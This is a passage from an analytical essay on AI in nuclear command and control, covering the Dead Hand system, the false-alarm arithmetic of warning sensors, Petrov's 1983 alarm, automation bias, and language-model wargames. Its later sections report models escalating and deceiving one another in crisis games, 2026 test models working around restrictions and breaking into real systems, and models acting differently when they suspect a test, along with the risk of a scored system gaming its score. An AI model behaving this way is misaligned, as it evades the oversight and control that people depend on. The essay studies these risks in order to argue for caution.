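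AI has no career to protect, so it could help with the rivalries that Sagan described. Fear of embarrassment before Congress would not have influenced an AI system's review of the command's bases in the 1950s. But somebody has to choose the system's data and decide what counts as a good answer. If an air force trained an AI adviser on its own war plans, the adviser would probably favor them. Language models also tend to agree with the person asking. AI would be most useful against service bias if civilians outside the service, like the RAND analysts, used it.

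Using AI to look for software flaws in a copy of the command network is safer than any of the three jobs, because the AI never touches the working system.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, the system would try to contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Perimeter did not use AI in the modern sense, and historians disagree about its details and whether it was ever fully in service.

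A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack can launch on warning, or it can arrange for retaliation without them. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, a system for such retaliation, told *Wired* in 2009 that it restrained his own side, because leaders who knew that revenge was certain could wait to see whether an alarm was real. Perimeter also responded to nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which are much harder to mistake than a distant launch. On this account, it supported Waltz's condition that a government need not fire early but weakened his condition on control. A fault in the sensors and a breakdown in communications could together have released the weapons. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter Americans who didn't know it existed.

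In 2019, the American defense scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a similar system for the United States, using AI with responses chosen in advance. They feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave the president no time to decide. General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, replied that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. A system that had to respond while enemy missiles were still in flight would be more dangerous than Perimeter, because it could not wait for an explosion to confirm the attack.

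Britain gets much of the benefit of automatic retaliation from its letters of last resort, which rely on a submarine commander instead of a computer. So the case for automatic retaliation is weakest for states with submarines at sea and strongest for a small state whose weapons and leaders an enemy can easily reach. Such a state is also likely to have the fewest sensors and the least money for testing.

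States could also give machines some control over nuclear use by putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz notes that uncrewed bombers or submarines could stay out for months and might be harder to destroy, which would help a country with few weapons. But nobody on board could notice that something was wrong. The United States decided to keep a crew on its B-21 bomber, and the general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop".

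### Why almost every alarm is false

A warning system can be right in 99.999 percent of its checks even though almost all of its alarms are false. Suppose a system checks for missiles every minute, gives one false alarm per 100,000 checks, and always detects a real attack. A year has about 525,600 minutes, so the system gives about five false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once in 10,000 years, there would be about 52,600 false alarms for every real one.

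Even if tension between countries raised the chance of an attack in a given week to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would still be false about 99 percent of the time.

A second sensor of the same quality helps a lot if it is fully independent. Both would give a false alarm in the same minute only about once in 19,000 years. Real attacks would be more frequent than that, so an alarm from both would be real about two times in three.

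The gain disappears if one cause can fool both sensors. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm in each check, and *s* the share of false alarms whose cause affects both sensors at once. The chance of a false double alarm in any check is about

sf + (1 − s)²f².

The second term is tiny, so even a small *s* dominates the result.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | How often both sensors give a false alarm | Chance that a double alarm is real |
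|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 19,000 years | About 2 in 3 |
| 0.1% | Once in 190 years | 1 in 54 |
| 1% | Once in 19 years | 1 in 530 |
| 10% | Once in 2 years | 1 in 5,300 |
| All | Five times a year | 1 in 53,000 |

AI could improve each sensor and still make the whole system worse. Suppose it cuts the false alarms from each sensor tenfold. If the sensors stay independent, a double alarm would be real more than 99 percent of the time. But if the same AI model interprets the data from both, and 1 percent of its false alarms come from an error that affects both at once, a double alarm would be real only about 1 time in 54. Leaders could trust a double alarm from the old sensors far more if those sensors were independent, even though each gave ten times as many false alarms.

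A government could measure each sensor's false alarm rate within a year or two. Common causes, which set off both sensors at once, produce false alarms too rarely to be measured this way. By the rule of three, 40 years without a false double alarm would show only that they probably happen less than once in 13 years. Engineers would have to look for shared weaknesses directly, for example by trying to fool both sensors with the same trick. The simplest protection is to have different teams build the two systems with different data and methods, and to build at least one without AI.

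### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The computer gave the alert its highest level of confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command center outside Moscow, was supposed to report an attack at once. Instead he told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm, according to *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026).

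Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He didn't think the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he didn't trust it. Ground radars showed nothing. In effect, he treated an alarm from one sensor as false, which such alarms nearly always are. He suspected that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack.

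Nazir and Imtiaz believe that a Soviet strike would have been almost certain if he had reported an attack. That is probably too strong, because his superiors could also have seen that the radars showed no missiles. But they would have had to decide in minutes, at a very tense time in the Cold War.

Software could reproduce some of Petrov's reasoning. A programmer can include the assumption that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and an AI that combined satellite and radar data would have rated the warning as less likely to be real. Petrov's suspicion of a fault that nobody had described to him is harder to reproduce. As Horowitz notes, a warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks. It would therefore learn its designers' idea of an attack, and might be very confident in its judgment of a reflection they never imagined.

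Nazir and Imtiaz describe a "default-to-delay" proposal, under which strange data would slow the system down instead of speeding up the alert. This would build Petrov's caution into the system. But a government would accept a delay only if it expected its weapons to survive a real attack, so this safeguard depends on Waltz's first condition.

### Sagan's mechanisms in software

Goal displacement has an almost exact counterpart in software. Engineers train an AI by scoring its answers, and the AI learns to raise its score, which may not be what the engineers wanted. If real attacks came once in 10,000 years, a warning system that checked every minute and always reported "no attack" would be wrong only once in about five billion checks. To keep an AI from learning to do this, the engineers must penalize missed attacks very heavily, which may teach it to raise the alarm too easily. They have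 to choose a balance between missed attacks and false alarms, and they have no record of real attacks to check their choice against.

AI's effect on fixed routines is more mixed. In 1962 American bombers kept flying a dangerous route for months after the Air Force had decided to change it. A software update can reach every command post on the same day, and no crew will keep using the old version out of habit, but any mistake in the update will spread just as fast. An AI can also keep applying patterns from its training data after the world has changed, for instance when a rival builds a new kind of missile or a company starts launching far more satellites.

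AI is most likely to make tight coupling worse. Kimball warns that it allows a higher pace of operations, which could leave people too little time to oversee decisions or even the plans behind them. The danger grows if both sides automate. One state's system might raise the alert level in response to a false alarm, and the other's might classify this as preparation for an attack. Stock markets had a similar problem on May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent. Prices fell and recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour. Exchanges now stop trading automatically after a sharp fall. Kimball wants comparable "tripwires" in command systems that would block any step toward nuclear use until a person approves it.

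Nuclear forces can't simply close for the afternoon, though, if a government thinks it is about to lose its missiles.

Hidden errors would be harder to find in an AI-run system. Officers could trace the false alarm at Moorestown to a test tape. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and engineers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. Kimball adds that an enemy could corrupt its training data. AI might help with Sagan's related problem of slow learning, because a computer can record every alarm and lacks the fear of blame that leads people to hide their errors. But people control the records, and a commander could delete a log as easily as someone altered the evidence at Malmstrom.

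AI could also create common-mode failures, in which systems that were once separate fail from the same cause. According to Kimball, the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. A cyberattack on the conventional part might then look like an attempt to disable the nuclear force, and an error in software written for conventional operations could spread to nuclear ones. Rival states' warning systems might even share a fault if they were trained on similar simulations.

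Software removes some of the human causes of the failures Sagan describes, such as fear of blame and loyalty to a military service, but does little about the structural causes. It helps most in a loosely coupled system, where people have time to check its answer against other evidence.

### Would people overrule the machine?

The promise of human control depends on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. Psychologists have tested this for decades and found that people tend to trust a computer's advice over other evidence, which is called automation bias.

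In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and gave instructions. The computer was usually right, but the researchers made it fail several times. When it missed a problem, the students who relied on it noticed the problem only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had no computer. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate readings on the other instruments contradicted it. Airline pilots made both kinds of error in a similar study.

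If warning officers behaved like these students, they would pass on about three of the five false alarms in a typical year. Real officers should do much better, because they train for years and know what is at stake. But they also have less time and far more stress, and most will never see a real attack to compare an alarm with.

Experience with AI seems to help. In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off with more knowledge. Among its officers, then, a nuclear command should worry most about those who have taken only a short course on the new system. Presidents may be a greater worry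 because they get little practice of any kind.

Advice from AI is also hard to question. Nazir and Imtiaz contrast Petrov, who understood how his satellites could fail, with an official who is told that a launch is 94 percent probable by a system whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The figure may mean only that the system detected 94 percent of simulated attacks. As the calculation above shows, the official could learn almost nothing from that about how often the system's alarms are real.

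False information can reach both the AI and the person meant to check it. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people shared AI-generated audio in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. An AI adviser that collected reports from the internet might repeat such a claim, and an official who had seen the same clip would mistake the AI's report for independent confirmation.

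Kimball proposes keeping any AI used for warning physically disconnected from the launch system and not using AI to choose nuclear targets. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the laureates Kimball addressed later called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations. Physical separation would stop an AI from launching weapons by itself, but a false warning from it could still convince a president to launch. Having officers record their own judgment before they see the AI's might be a better safeguard against this, because the two would remain separate pieces of evidence. Researchers could test this cheaply by replaying old false alarms to real warning crews.

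### Language models in crisis games

Several teams have let language models play national leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, ranging from waiting or negotiating to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and even when the game began without conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

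The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts and compared their choices with those of language models. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. The comparison is useful because, without human players, researchers can't tell whether a model is unusually aggressive or the game rewards aggression.

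Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in early 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than for destroying a country. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Nazir and Imtiaz, who summarize the study, stress that the models deceived one another without being told to and never chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. One model was restrained when a game had no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This result matters most for nuclear command, because a leader who wants to launch on warning always faces a deadline.

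The evidence doesn't support Nazir and Imtiaz's conclusion that the study "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo". Three models played 21 games under one set of rules, and they may well have treated the crisis as a game to win. People do strange things in games too, but the political scientist Reid Pauly found that officials who played American war games during the Cold War were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The results are a good reason not to let these models advise a president without much more testing. They are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, which could be more or less often than in the games.

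### From test models to military systems

A military warning system would probably be a narrow program that takes in sensor data and gives a probability, with no ability to plan or deceive anybody. It would not be a chatbot, so the crisis games provide almost no evidence about it. The false-alarm calculation still applies fully, and so do the studies of automation bias, because those studies are about the people who use the program.

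The games are more relevant to AI advisers, since a government might well build one from a commercial language model and train it on classified material. That training could make the model more cautious or teach it the preference for offense that Sagan found in war plans. Its makers would need to repeat the games with the finished system, include human players for comparison, and use rules that don't reward victory at any cost.

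Security tests in 2026 gave another reason for caution. AI companies and government testers reported that some leading models had acted recklessly, working around restrictions to finish their tasks and breaking into real computer systems. In several cases the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. Mistaking a real setting for a simulation is the opposite of the error in November 1979, when American officers briefly mistook an exercise for an attack, but it could be just as serious in a system that controls weapons. This evidence applies to AI agents that can act on a network and has little bearing on a program that only classifies images.

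The newest models behaved better in such tests, but they often suspected they were being tested. This makes their good results harder to interpret, because a model might act differently once it believes the situation is real. The problem would be especially bad in nuclear command. If a force holds 50 exercises a year and a real attack comes once in 10,000 years, there are 500,000 exercises for every attack. An AI that reasoned well would assume that any attack it saw was an exercise, so its behavior in exercises could not show what it would do if it became convinced that an attack was real.

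The obvious remedy, feeding simulated attacks into the working system without any sign that they are simulated, could itself cause false alarms. Test data in a live warning system helped cause those of 1962 and 1979.
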